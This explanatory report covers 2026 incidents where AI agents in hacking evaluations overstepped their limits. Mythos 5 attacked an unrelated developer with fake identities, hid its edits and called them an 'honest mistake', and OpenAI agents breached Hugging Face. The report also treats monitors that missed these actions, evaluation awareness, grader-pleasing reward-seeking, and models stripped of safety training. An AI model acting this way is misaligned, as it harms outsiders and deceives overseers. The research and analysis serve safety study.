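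AISI reviewed runs by seven models and found 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the 19 actions were part of one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

That agent first tried permitted methods, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). When these failed, it concluded that its target must get software from GitHub, a site where developers share code. It searched for a suitable project and chose one run by a developer with no connection to the test. This was an attempted supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that the real target is expected to install later.

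The agent submitted a malicious change to the project and created several fake identities to press the developer to accept it. Another person examined the code and warned publicly that it was malicious. The agent then edited its earlier activity to look harmless, called the problem an "honest mistake" and tried to add the malicious code again while appearing to fix it. The developer never accepted the change, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. But AISI says harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases, because preventing it depended on human vigilance rather than any technical barrier.

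This conduct was worse in one respect than Anthropic's four incidents, in which the models had not tried to hide what they did. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) quotes Anthropic calling it "a severe form of dishonesty". One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind. This resembles the message board that OpenAI's agents used, but on a much smaller scale.

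AISI blames the test setup as well as the model's persistence. The model had open internet access, and the test had no real-time monitoring. The prompts contained no instruction against acting on the open internet or manipulating people, because AISI had not thought safety-trained models needed one. Some tasks were also misconfigured, so that their instructions prohibited the intended solution.

Unlike the prompts in Anthropic's incidents, the instructions for the misconfigured tasks did set a limit. XenoSpectrum reports that 10 Mythos 5 runs had the faulty instructions and that in seven of them the model tried to attack the forbidden part of the network anyway. (These are not the same 10 runs as those with actions against outsiders.) The forbidden part was actually the intended target, so no outsider was at risk, but the model did not know that. Missing instructions therefore cannot fully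 explain the attacks. Impossible tasks cannot fully explain them either, because AISI found that in some runs the agent attacked outsiders even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge properly.

### Telling Mythos 5 that the developer was real

AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations of this incident on October 23. Anthropic studied the most serious transcript in depth and then the eight other runs in which Mythos 5 had gone out of scope. According to XenoSpectrum's summary, the model repeatedly guessed at the test machine's password in six of those eight runs, and in five it tried to plant instructions for AI systems that it expected to review its code. Anthropic rated the incident about as serious as the PyPI one.

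When a transcript grows too long for a model to handle, software replaces it with a summary, and the model continues from there. Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI used these summaries for a form of resampling. They took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious change and inserted up to 16 clarifications indicating that the developer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet was real. They then either let a model continue for up to 50 turns, with simulated results, or asked it directly about the developer and the scope of the test. They ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification.

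The original summary called real people "personas", which carried the model's mistake from one stretch of work to the next as if it were an established fact. The researchers replaced this wording with neutral terms in all their experiments, so Mythos 5 was given a fairer description than it had during the incident.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 wrote more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. It still continued the attack in every run with all 16 clarifications. After the researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

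This looks inconsistent with Anthropic's finding that one plain sentence kept Mythos 5 from its original plan. Timing may explain the difference. Anthropic placed its sentence in the latest output, before the model had committed to the plan, whereas AISI's clarifications were in a summary of an attack already well under way. The fading effect of Anthropic's scope reminders is consistent with this explanation. AISI also notes that operators would normally put such limits in the prompt, where a model might give them more weight.

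Mythos 5 was the worst case, but other models also continued the attack. Across the ten models in this experiment, 42% of runs did so. The gap between a model's answers and its actions looks wider or narrower depending on what the researchers asked. When they asked only whether the developer was real, they saw a clear gap in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 but not in OpenAI's models.

The researchers also examined the models' reasons for thinking the developer was simulated, and listed 15 kinds that they considered clearly invalid. Mythos 5 often treated the project's file of instructions for Claude as evidence, although human programmers who use Claude keep such files too. It sometimes cited the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial. It also argued that a well-designed exercise would never require attacking a real stranger, so the developer could not be real. It was assuming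 that attacking the developer was part of the exercise, which was the point in question.

All the invalid reasons supported the conclusion that the developer was simulated. Less capable Claude models gave fewer invalid reasons, so a lack of ability does not explain them well. AISI calls the pattern "motivated reasoning", with finishing the task as the probable motive. This is close to what Anthropic means by biased reasoning. The researchers suspect that training favoured models whose conclusions help them finish tasks, but they had no access to the training and call their evidence indirect.

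### Comparing models on 100 invented scenarios

AISI tested whether the incident was a fluke by having an automated system write 100 security challenges, each with a permitted target and a history of failed attempts. Everything was again simulated. AISI counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise. The results appear below, alongside the results of Anthropic's capture-the-flag exercises for any model that both organisations tested.

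| Model | Severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Attempt to deliver malicious code to an outsider (AISI) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | not tested | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not tested | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | not tested | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | not tested | 0% |

Mythos 5 had a much higher rate than the other models in both sets of tests, but the results for newer models differ widely. Mythos 5.1 almost never did this in one set and did it a third of the time in the other. The difference is partly due to what each test counts. Creating a fake identity is enough to count as severe harm in Anthropic's exercises, while AISI's figure covers only the last stage of an attack. Anthropic's exercises also left no permitted way to succeed.

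A result of zero attacks doesn't always show that a model objected to attacking. When Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 held back, they mostly wrote in their reasoning that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5, Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 mostly held back because of practical obstacles. A model that stops because it cannot open an account may well continue once it can. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that, in tests before that model's release, OpenAI's models did attack more often with each generation.

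GPT-6 Astra's 32% is the hardest figure to interpret. In 89% of its runs, the model correctly stated that the results of its commands were fabricated, so it might behave differently on a real network. Its attacks were still outside the limits of its task.

### Better training or better at spotting tests

A model that detects that its surroundings are simulated may do things it would avoid in reality, so the test overstates the danger. But if it detects that the test is about its own conduct, it may behave unusually well, and the test understates the danger. This second effect, usually called evaluation awareness, is the main reason to doubt the good results of Anthropic's newer models.

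Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of the 100-scenario runs. When asked afterwards what the test was for, it named alignment in 45% of its answers. Both rates were much higher for the newer Anthropic models, so the researchers cannot say with confidence whether these models attack less because their alignment has improved or because they recognise the test. The researchers suspect that test awareness explains part of the improvement in Opus 5.5.

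Anthropic has some direct evidence that training matters. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few early training tasks designed to teach appropriate limits, and another version without them. In one type of task, something legitimately blocks the model's progress, and the model earns a reward only if it accepts failure and does not try to get around the obstacle. The version trained without these tasks did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released that one. Anthropic is now reasonably confident that leaving the tasks out was a mistake.

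In a later experiment, Anthropic took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through training and continued training it on a wider range of impossible tasks. It then scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 1 is best. The average was 5.2 at the midway point, 4.1 for the released model and 2.8 for the version with the additional tasks. This comparison is the best evidence for the training explanation, since all three versions share the same early training. It does not rule out the other explanation, because a model trained on many impossible tasks may learn to stop when it should or may learn to recognize tests of stopping, and either would improve the score.

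Replaying the real incidents offers a partial check, because those records were not written to test alignment and presumably contain fewer hints of a test. When restarted from the point where Mythos 5 committed to its PyPI plan, Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time, Mythos 5.1 about 85%, and Opus 5 every time. On the internal research model's transcript, however, Opus 5 almost never held back. These tests show an improvement, but they covered only a single turn and asked the newer models to continue another model's work, so they do not establish how those models would behave over a whole task.

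Anthropic found no single root cause for Mythos 5's behaviour, but it did find small-scale precedents in training, mostly in tasks on mock websites where a fault blocked the intended solution. In about 0.025% of training episodes, the model did something reckless or dishonest and excused it on the grounds that the environment was simulated. In one episode, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card because it believed, correctly, that it was in "a sandbox anyway". A model that practises almost entirely in simulations may learn to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure, and to treat reckless or dishonest actions there as acceptable.

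The two organisations draw somewhat different conclusions. Anthropic regards the incidents as serious but not as a new kind of misalignment, and thinks current training methods can probably correct these particular failures. It also admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of anything this severe. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing its uncertainty after the incidents. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic's October assessment again suggests that better alignment training may have contributed to the newer models' improvement.

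AISI is less willing to credit training. Its researchers advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model says it is in a simulation, because models also say this when it is false. They cite OpenAI's finding that its models showed signs of believing they were in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal work with them, none of which was simulated. AISI also paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident, and resumed most of its testing around the start of October, once it had tightened internet access and added live monitoring (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

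Models' awareness of being tested has kept rising since then. In 43% of transcripts from Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, internal readings linked this awareness to a choice the model made, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic publishes these percentages with little or no estimate of how the awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even of whether it improves or worsens it.

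## Were these models misaligned, or did they only lack safeguards?

Most of the models in the July 2026 incidents were misaligned and also had too few safeguards. Commentators disagree about why the models attacked, which matters because each explanation would require a different fix.

### Did the models do what they were asked?

Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, said of the Hugging Face break-in that "the model here was doing what it was asked". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert, used almost the same words. On this view, OpenAI's agents hacked because OpenAI told them to, and any fault lies in the instructions. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, makes a similar argument about AISI's incident: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She thinks that talk of AI "going rogue" can hide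 the human decisions behind such incidents.

This account fits poorly with ExploitGym's public prompts. They give the agent one target server and one vulnerability, and they state that reaching the flag through an unrelated weakness does not meet the requirement. Attacking Hugging Face broke both conditions. OpenAI has not published the prompt it actually used, so a looser version is possible. But at least one agent wrote during the attack that its user had authorised only the target server. (A defender of Stamos could answer that the public prompt defines what counts as a solution and never forbids touching other machines. That is true, but a human tester who broke into an outside company on those grounds would convince nobody.)

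An experiment by Anthropic helps answer this question because it gave different models the same instructions. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack and made the exploits easy, so that the result would depend more on a model's willingness than on its skill. The task had no honest solution. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that exploiting an unrelated vulnerability did not count, and the models could come across a message board where other agents had left notes on how to attack Hugging Face. None of the eight production models attacked, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to reward hack did so in 38% of runs.

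Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that that version had practised on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. The same model without the extra training did not misbehave to the same degree. If one model attacks and another does not under identical instructions, the instructions alone cannot be the cause. This comparison is the closest published match to the controlled training experiment that OpenAI's account lacks, although it used another company's model. The production models' zero scores deserve some caution, because the whole setting was simulated and the models may have recognised a test. Mythos 5 also scored zero here, but it took severely harmful actions in most runs of Anthropic's capture-the-flag exercises.

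Stamos's explanation fits some of Anthropic's own incidents better, though he was not discussing them. The prompts in those incidents set no scope, and Opus 4.7 stopped attacking the real company when the operator told it to in a note. His explanation only partly fits AISI's incident. The prompts there left out a rule against acting on the open internet, but Mythos 5 also attacked a part of the test network that its instructions had expressly put off limits.

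### Was monitoring the common failure?

Ciaran Martin, the founding chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had lumped together incidents with different causes. OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, Anthropic and Meta connected their models to the internet by mistake, and AISI did so on purpose. Martin said that "the common failure was that they weren't being monitored."

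The lack of safeguards mostly explains why the attacks lasted so long. Anthropic admits that it generally reviewed evaluation transcripts only afterwards, and only a sample of them. It found its incidents only when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. AISI had no live monitor for its agents' actions either.

OpenAI's case fits less well, because its staff investigated an alert two weeks before the attack and let the run continue. Better detection would not have changed that decision. OpenAI now expects staff who receive a serious alert to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company also says that its current monitor, which reads chains of thought, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

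Monitoring limits the damage after a model starts misbehaving. Martin's diagnosis therefore fits almost any explanation of why the models attacked, and he does not offer it as one.

### What each diagnosis would require

A bad specification is a set of instructions that leaves out something the operator wanted, and the remedy is to write better ones. Anthropic now asks outside testers to list the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries in every prompt, and to phrase the boundaries as instructions. The statement "You do not have internet access" was false in Anthropic's July incidents, and Anthropic thinks it may have led Claude to question whether the systems it saw were real. An instruction such as "You should not access the internet" still applies if somebody has misconfigured the network. Testers should also check that each challenge has a solution. These measures take little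 effort, but they help only as far as the model follows instructions, and Mythos 5 tended to follow a reminder about scope for just a few turns.

If the model understood a clear instruction and disobeyed it, a clearer prompt will help much less, and the developer has to change the training. Anthropic had begun changing its training before the incidents. In February it discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training because the model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults such as broken tasks and opportunities to cheat. Some faulty environments stayed in use because human reviewers dismissed the automated warnings as false positives. OpenAI plans to use graders that penalise misaligned behaviour across more of its training,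 and to set severity thresholds at which staff must intervene.

Another possibility is that the developer withheld or weakened some alignment training before the test. The incident would then be weak evidence of whether the developer's alignment methods work, since it did not fully apply them. The developer would need to apply those methods fully to its internal models, or stop running such models anywhere they might escape.

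OpenAI has published too little to settle whether this happened. Apart from the research model's training for persistence and collaboration, it has disclosed little about that model except that it was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. It also states that research workloads often lack production safeguards "such as safety classifiers and model training", which suggests that some of the usual safety training may have been missing. It has not said which alignment training the research model received, how it reduced either model's refusals, or whether it expected either model to follow the Model Spec during tests. (Neither can have lacked alignment training altogether, because developers have to train a model to follow instructions at all.)

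GPT-5.6 Sol fits this explanation poorly. Customers use a version of the same model, so it had presumably received most of its normal alignment training before OpenAI reduced its refusals. Agents running on it still attacked Hugging Face, although there were few of them and they could use the many discoveries other agents had posted on a message board.

More is known about Mythos 5, because Anthropic trained one version with a few alignment tasks and released another without them. But differences between the two may not be due only to those tasks. Anthropic also trained the released version with a new penalty for asking unnecessary clarifying questions, and a model that asks fewer questions may be more inclined to guess at its scope.

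OpenAI concluded that the Hugging Face attack was misaligned behaviour in "an outlier scenario", which required impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents to coincide. The word "outlier" is hard to accept, because unsolved tasks were common in the test, OpenAI had trained the persistence deliberately, and agents had been leaving each other messages since May. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that similar behaviour at several developers suggests a stubborn problem rather than a quirk of one company's training. He said developers have every commercial reason to prevent it but "still can't do it".

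On the published evidence, disobedience best describes what most of the agents did at Hugging Face. They may have disobeyed partly because training was withheld from them.

### What the missing safeguards would have stopped

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, this tendency could be more than 100 times lower with OpenAI's production system prompt and harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) than with the short, generic prompts OpenAI uses to evaluate research models. OpenAI also ran its automatic review on records from the attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested.

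OpenAI has not published the underlying rates, and even a large reduction can leave a problem at this scale. Suppose 5% of 20,000 agents would break out without the production set-up. A 100-fold reduction would cut the number from 1,000 to 10. Even 10 could matter, because in July one agent's discovery was often enough for hundreds of others.

Besides its cyber classifiers, Anthropic tested two other safeguards on the records of its three main incidents. Auto mode, a feature of its coding tool Claude Code, checks each proposed action and can deny it. An offline monitor reads transcripts afterwards and alerts staff.

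| Model in the incident | Cyber classifiers | Share of actions auto mode would have denied | Offline monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Would have blocked it | 66% | Would probably have missed it |
| Opus 4.7 | Would have blocked it | 55% | Would have flagged it |
| Internal research model | Would have blocked it | 7% | Would have flagged it |

Anthropic concludes that auto mode would have stopped the incidents involving Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 but not the one involving the research model. That model's transcript looked unusually similar to an ordinary capture-the-flag exercise, which auto mode's instructions allow.

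The classifiers triggered in every case, but always on the opening instructions, before the model had done anything, probably because those instructions described an offensive hacking exercise. When Anthropic ran them on the models' actions alone, they still flagged more than 40% of turns in each transcript, including many from before the model reached the internet. They would therefore have stopped the permitted attack as well as the forbidden one, so the tests would have been useless with the classifiers on.

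The offline monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought and left only the actions, the monitor flagged about 50%. By contrast, it flagged the research model's incident only because that model eventually noticed the harm and wrote about it. From the actions alone, it flagged nothing. Hiding the chain of thought from monitors would therefore catch more of Mythos 5's actions but miss the research model's incident.

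Anthropic has since built live monitors for sandbox escapes, and these reliably catch the behaviour in transcripts of the incidents. However, Anthropic designed them after the incidents, and a live agent, unlike a transcript, can change course when a monitor steps in. Many of OpenAI's agents had reasoned about how to get past security checks.

### Why a safe system can contain a misaligned model

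A system is safe if the model, its safeguards and its human supervisors together prevent harm, while a model is aligned if it would keep to its limits even without the other protections. The retrospective tests mostly measure the safety of the system. For example, a classifier that blocks a session based on the prompt would do so whether or not the model is aligned, so its success doesn't show whether the model is aligned.

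A system prompt is an exception, because it works only if the model is disposed to follow it. OpenAI's 100-fold reduction therefore suggests that its models may break out much less when told to stay within bounds. This is the best evidence for Stamos's side of the argument, better than anything in the public prompts, but it has two weaknesses. OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt together, so the effect of the instructions alone is unknown. A model might also behave well under a production prompt because it has learned that good behaviour is expected in that setting, in which case the restraint could disappear in another.

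A model's response to being blocked can also help show whether it is misaligned. In a limited number of experiments, Anthropic restarted its models from the point where auto mode would have denied an action. Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company, while Mythos 5 often tried something similar by another route and was blocked again. Auto mode would probably have protected outsiders in both cases, but only Opus 4.7 acted as though it accepted the limit.

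A misaligned model can also weaken the safeguards around it. The same reasoning that kept Mythos 5 attacking also led the offline monitor to treat the attack as less concerning, so the model's alignment and the monitor failed for the same reason. Multiplying their separate failure rates would have greatly underestimated the chance of both failing.

### Models that side with their grader

It is hard to measure whether a model has restraint of its own. A model that pursues whatever its grader rewards will behave just like one that pursues what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026), a collaboration between Apollo Research and OpenAI, reported a way to tell the two apart. It defines reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs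 about what the grader rewards. This is broader than reward hacking, which a model can do out of a narrow habit without representing a grader at all.

The researchers used training rather than a prompt to change the model's beliefs about what its grader prefers, because a capable model may disbelieve the prompt or recognise it as a test.

1. They generated thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and internal memos, describing a world in which the grader prefers one behaviour and another party prefers the opposite. The other party was the model's users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, a fictional European law.
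2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared their behaviour.

If *R* is the rate at which a copy shows behaviour *f*, the measure is

gap = *R*(grader prefers *f*, other party opposes it) − *R*(grader opposes *f*, other party prefers it).

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The swap matters because, in early trials, a model that learned only what one party preferred tended to assume that the others agreed, so the researchers could not tell whom it was trying to please.

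They applied the method to four snapshots of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, taken from a training run before any safety training. Most of the tests used trivial choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, while the outcomes of conflicts between the other parties changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on some sets and uncertain on others.

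A further test measured honesty by having the model promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, which it then found it needed to finish the task. A late snapshot broke its promise in 87% of runs when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. When it had learned that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished, it broke its promise in 9%. The gap was 78 percentage points, compared with 16 for an early snapshot (40% against 24%). The late snapshot had broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so the training mainly made it honest when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

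The researchers also tested the method on models whose tendencies they knew. Redwood Research had trained a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to reward hack. Its average gap on one style choice was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. In a similar version of Kimi K2.5, another open-weight model, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15. The method worked less well on a model trained to please users, which still slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

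These results make it more plausible that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face because they were trying to do what they presumed their grader wanted. The agents had a flag that would have earned full marks, but they kept attacking for days to satisfy a check they only imagined. The study also shows what training for capability alone can produce, which is relevant if OpenAI's research model had little alignment training.

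Højmark and colleagues do not show that reward-seeking caused the attack. They studied one training run of an older model on mostly short coding tasks, and none of their tests involved attacking anyone. The artificial documents may also have changed the models in ways the researchers did not notice. Reward-seeking is a poor explanation for some of the July behaviour, such as agents giving up their own chance of success to gather information for others. It also does not obviously explain the attacks by Mythos 5, whose stated excuse was that its targets were simulated, not that a grader wanted the attacks.

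Adding the withheld alignment training might not make a model aligned. Højmark and colleagues warn that such training may teach a reward-seeking model what graders look for without changing what it pursues. The model would then score better on alignment tests, but it might not behave any better when it believed that nobody was grading it.

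## What changes when an attacker's model has had its safety training removed?

A model that has lost its safety training stops declining requests, and it may lose its restraint towards the people it harms. It usually keeps most of its skill and the habits it learned from the rest of its training, which can cause trouble for the attacker as well as the victim. Most published experiments suggest that losing refusals doesn't make a model malicious in general, unless further training rewards harmful behaviour.

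### How attackers come to face no refusals

An attacker can download an open-weight model and alter it until it no longer refuses, or choose one whose developer gave it little safety training. The attacker can also lie to a hosted model, for instance by claiming to be a tester with the system owner's permission.

A deceived model still has its safety training, so it may stop if it finds evidence of the lie, and its provider can still block requests or close the account. Neither protection exists when an altered model runs on the attacker's own machines. A deceived model's help with an attack is also weaker evidence of misalignment, because it may be acting much as an honest contractor would after seeing a forged contract, whereas an altered model would do the work without being deceived.

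Criminals seem to find hosted models unreliable. *Хакеры массово бойкотируют ChatGPT, Claude и Gemini* ("Hackers are boycotting ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini en masse"; Antipov, 2026) summarises the third annual report on AI in cyberattacks by the security company ReliaQuest. According to the report, restrictions in Claude, Grok, Gemini and ChatGPT interrupt attacks partway through, and criminals cannot consistently get around them, even though prompts for doing so circulate widely. Many have therefore moved to open-weight models such as Qwen, Dolphin and Mistral, which are weaker but behave more predictably and leave no provider able to cut off the session.

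Antipov calls all of these models "uncensored", without distinguishing altered models from those released with weak safety training. Standard versions of Qwen have safety training, so criminals who get no refusals from Qwen are probably using altered copies.

ReliaQuest found that AI had created almost no new kinds of attack. Criminals used it at nearly every stage of familiar attacks, from fake login pages to malicious code, and it made those attacks faster, cheaper and harder to notice. In one case, attackers used AI to install a hidden remote-control script on a server within a minute. ReliaQuest also concludes that defenders still have the advantage, partly because of the restrictions on leading models and partly because of AI-based defences. It sells such defences, so it has an interest in crediting them. The preference for open-weight models is easier to believe, because a tool that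 may stop halfway through a break-in can leave the intruder exposed.

Antipov gives no measure of how far open-weight models trail hosted ones at cyber tasks. The gap probably matters little for writing a convincing email but a great deal for finding and exploiting unknown flaws. Even the best hosted model in the original ExploitGym paper solved fewer than a fifth of the tasks, and an attacker with a weaker model would presumably solve fewer. The gap gives defenders time but won't protect them permanently, because a developer cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

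### What the model loses and what it keeps

Altering a model so that it stops refusing harmful requests can also damage it in other ways. In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) compared three ways of altering two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. All three brought the models close to the top of a five-point scale of harmful compliance, but the side effects varied widely. In the worst case, Llama's score on a test of school science questions fell from 51.8% to 32.5%, while other altered versions scored about as well as the original.

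Some of the altered models could still recognise harm. When asked to assess a harmful request, they answered that it broke the rules and that a safe assistant should refuse it, but they carried out the same request when given it directly. A reminder to consider safety first made one of these models almost completely safe again, although an attacker has no reason to include such a reminder.

As in AISI's simulations, a model could identify an action as harmful and still take it. Removing safety training can take away a model's restraint without affecting its ability to identify harm.

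Habits from the rest of training probably survive too. The o3 snapshots that learned to side with their grader had received no safety training, so there is little reason to expect that removing refusals would remove that habit. Persistence probably survives as well, because it helps a model finish hard tasks whether or not they are harmful. This is an inference, because Kabir and Tiganj mainly tested answers to single requests and did not run their models through long attacks.

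### Is such a model aligned with the attacker?

An altered model is aligned with the attacker only to the extent that it reliably does what the attacker wants. Attackers usually want something more specific than damage. Suppose a thief tells an agent to copy an insurer's customer database without being noticed. The agent finds that a hosting company stores the database and also serves several hospitals. It breaks into the hosting company and knocks the hospitals' systems offline in the process.

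The thief now has the data, but police in several countries are looking for whoever attacked the hospitals. A model with some concern for outsiders might have stopped at the hosting company or asked what to do, which would have protected the hospitals and served the thief too. Extortionists have a similar problem, because they rely on being able to restore the files they lock, and an agent that destroys those files takes away their means of getting paid.

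The agent may also mislead its operator about what it has achieved. Kabir and Tiganj found that some altered models claimed to have completed actions they could not perform, and invented information about things that do not exist. They call this capability-blind compliance. A model that has learned never to refuse harmful requests may also stop refusing impossible ones. The researchers greatly reduced the false claims through further training without restoring refusals of harmful requests, so a skilled attacker could probably correct this fault.

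An attacker would find it harder to correct an agent that games its score. If the attacker judges agents by how many working passwords they collect, an agent might create new accounts and report those passwords as stolen. OpenAI had the same difficulty with ExploitGym, and an attacker is likely to have fewer people checking the results.

The July attack on Hugging Face is the closest real example of a model going beyond what its operator intended in this way, although OpenAI had reduced its models' refusals rather than removed all their safety training. A criminal running the same agents would have had no more control than OpenAI did over which company they attacked.

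### Does training a model to do harm make it malicious?

A more serious possibility is that altering a model gives it a general tendency to do harm, including to the person using it. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe such an effect, which they call emergent misalignment, in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw and no warning about it. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

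The model also began to behave badly on subjects unrelated to code. When the researchers asked it a set of ordinary questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. It advised a user who was tired of her husband to hire a killer, and it said that AI should enslave humans. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%.

The part of this study most relevant to attackers' models is a comparison group that the researchers trained simply to stop refusing harmful requests. These models complied with such requests but did not show the same broad misalignment. The models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, while giving malicious answers to innocent ones.

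The effect also largely disappeared when the training examples contained the same insecure code but the user had asked for it, for example for teaching. Betley and colleagues suggest that the implied intent matters more than the code itself. An assistant betrays a trusting user by slipping a flaw into their program, but not by supplying flawed code on request. In most of an attacker's training examples, the user would openly ask for malicious code and the assistant would provide it, so training on them should produce an obedient model more often than a treacherous one.

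Kabir and Tiganj found, however, that models trained to comply with a single category of harmful request went on to comply with nearly every other category, with an average score of about 4.6 out of 5. Models trained on privacy violations were the main exception. An attacker who wants help with one crime can therefore end up with a model that will help with most others. This is a broader loss of refusals, and it does not show that the model has begun to cause harm unprompted.

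#### Models that never learned to refuse

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI tested a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests. The model showed no general malice, but it gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, all in a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user.

Wang and colleagues trained two versions of a model, an ordinary one and one without safety training, on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Both became broadly misaligned, to a similar degree. But when the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model, o3-mini, for wrong answers, the version without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the ordinary one. They suspect that the starting model matters more in reinforcement learning because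 the model learns from its own attempts.

This could matter for an attacker who goes beyond removing refusals and rewards an agent for successful break-ins. That attacker would be using reinforcement learning on a model without safety training, the combination that had the worst results in Wang and colleagues' experiments. The comparison is loose, because the researchers rewarded bad advice and insecure code, and no agent in their study attacked anything.

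Some evidence suggests that removing refusals can have wider effects. OpenAI calls models whose refusals it has reduced or removed for testing "rail-free", and Anthropic's related term is "helpful-only". Researchers have reported that general rail-free models sometimes wrote in their chains of thought about ignoring human values. That looks like a broader change than the 7% in narrow areas that Wang and colleagues found. Both results may be right, since they concern different models, and a model can write such a thing without acting on it.

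#### How common the effect is

Later studies suggest that emergent misalignment is less universal than it first appeared. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models. They used 240 prompts and compared each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code, to separate the effect of the security flaws from the general degradation that any extra training can cause. GPT-4o again became misaligned, but only two of the open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, did so in both training runs.

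They also point out that the original 20% came from eight questions that the researchers picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On the 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites another study of open-weight models, in which Dickson found rates well under 1%.

The low rates are less reassuring than they look, because larger models seem more likely to be misaligned. Both models that Schreiber and Goldstein found consistently misaligned have more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), while Dickson tested models of 32 billion or fewer. Attackers looking for new vulnerabilities will want the most capable open-weight models they can run, which tend to be large. A criminal with a single ordinary computer has to use a smaller model, which is probably less likely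 to be misaligned.

Schreiber and Goldstein trained models on insecure code and on medical data. They did not test their opening example, in which a defence ministry trains a model to refuse less and accidentally gets one that deceives its users and sabotages systems. The comparison group in Betley and colleagues' study suggests that training a model to refuse less has a different effect from training on such data.

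Researchers also disagree about whether stopping the training early prevents misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein found seven training runs in which open-weight models became misaligned. In five of them, an earlier copy of the model had already learned at least 90% of the task and showed no statistically significant misalignment. Betley and colleagues had concluded from a smaller Qwen model that early stopping was unlikely to work, because the model kept improving at the task after misalignment appeared. Whether early stopping works depends largely on how much skill the trainer is willing to give up. A model with no statistically significant misalignment may also still have a small amount, which would matter if it takes thousands of actions.

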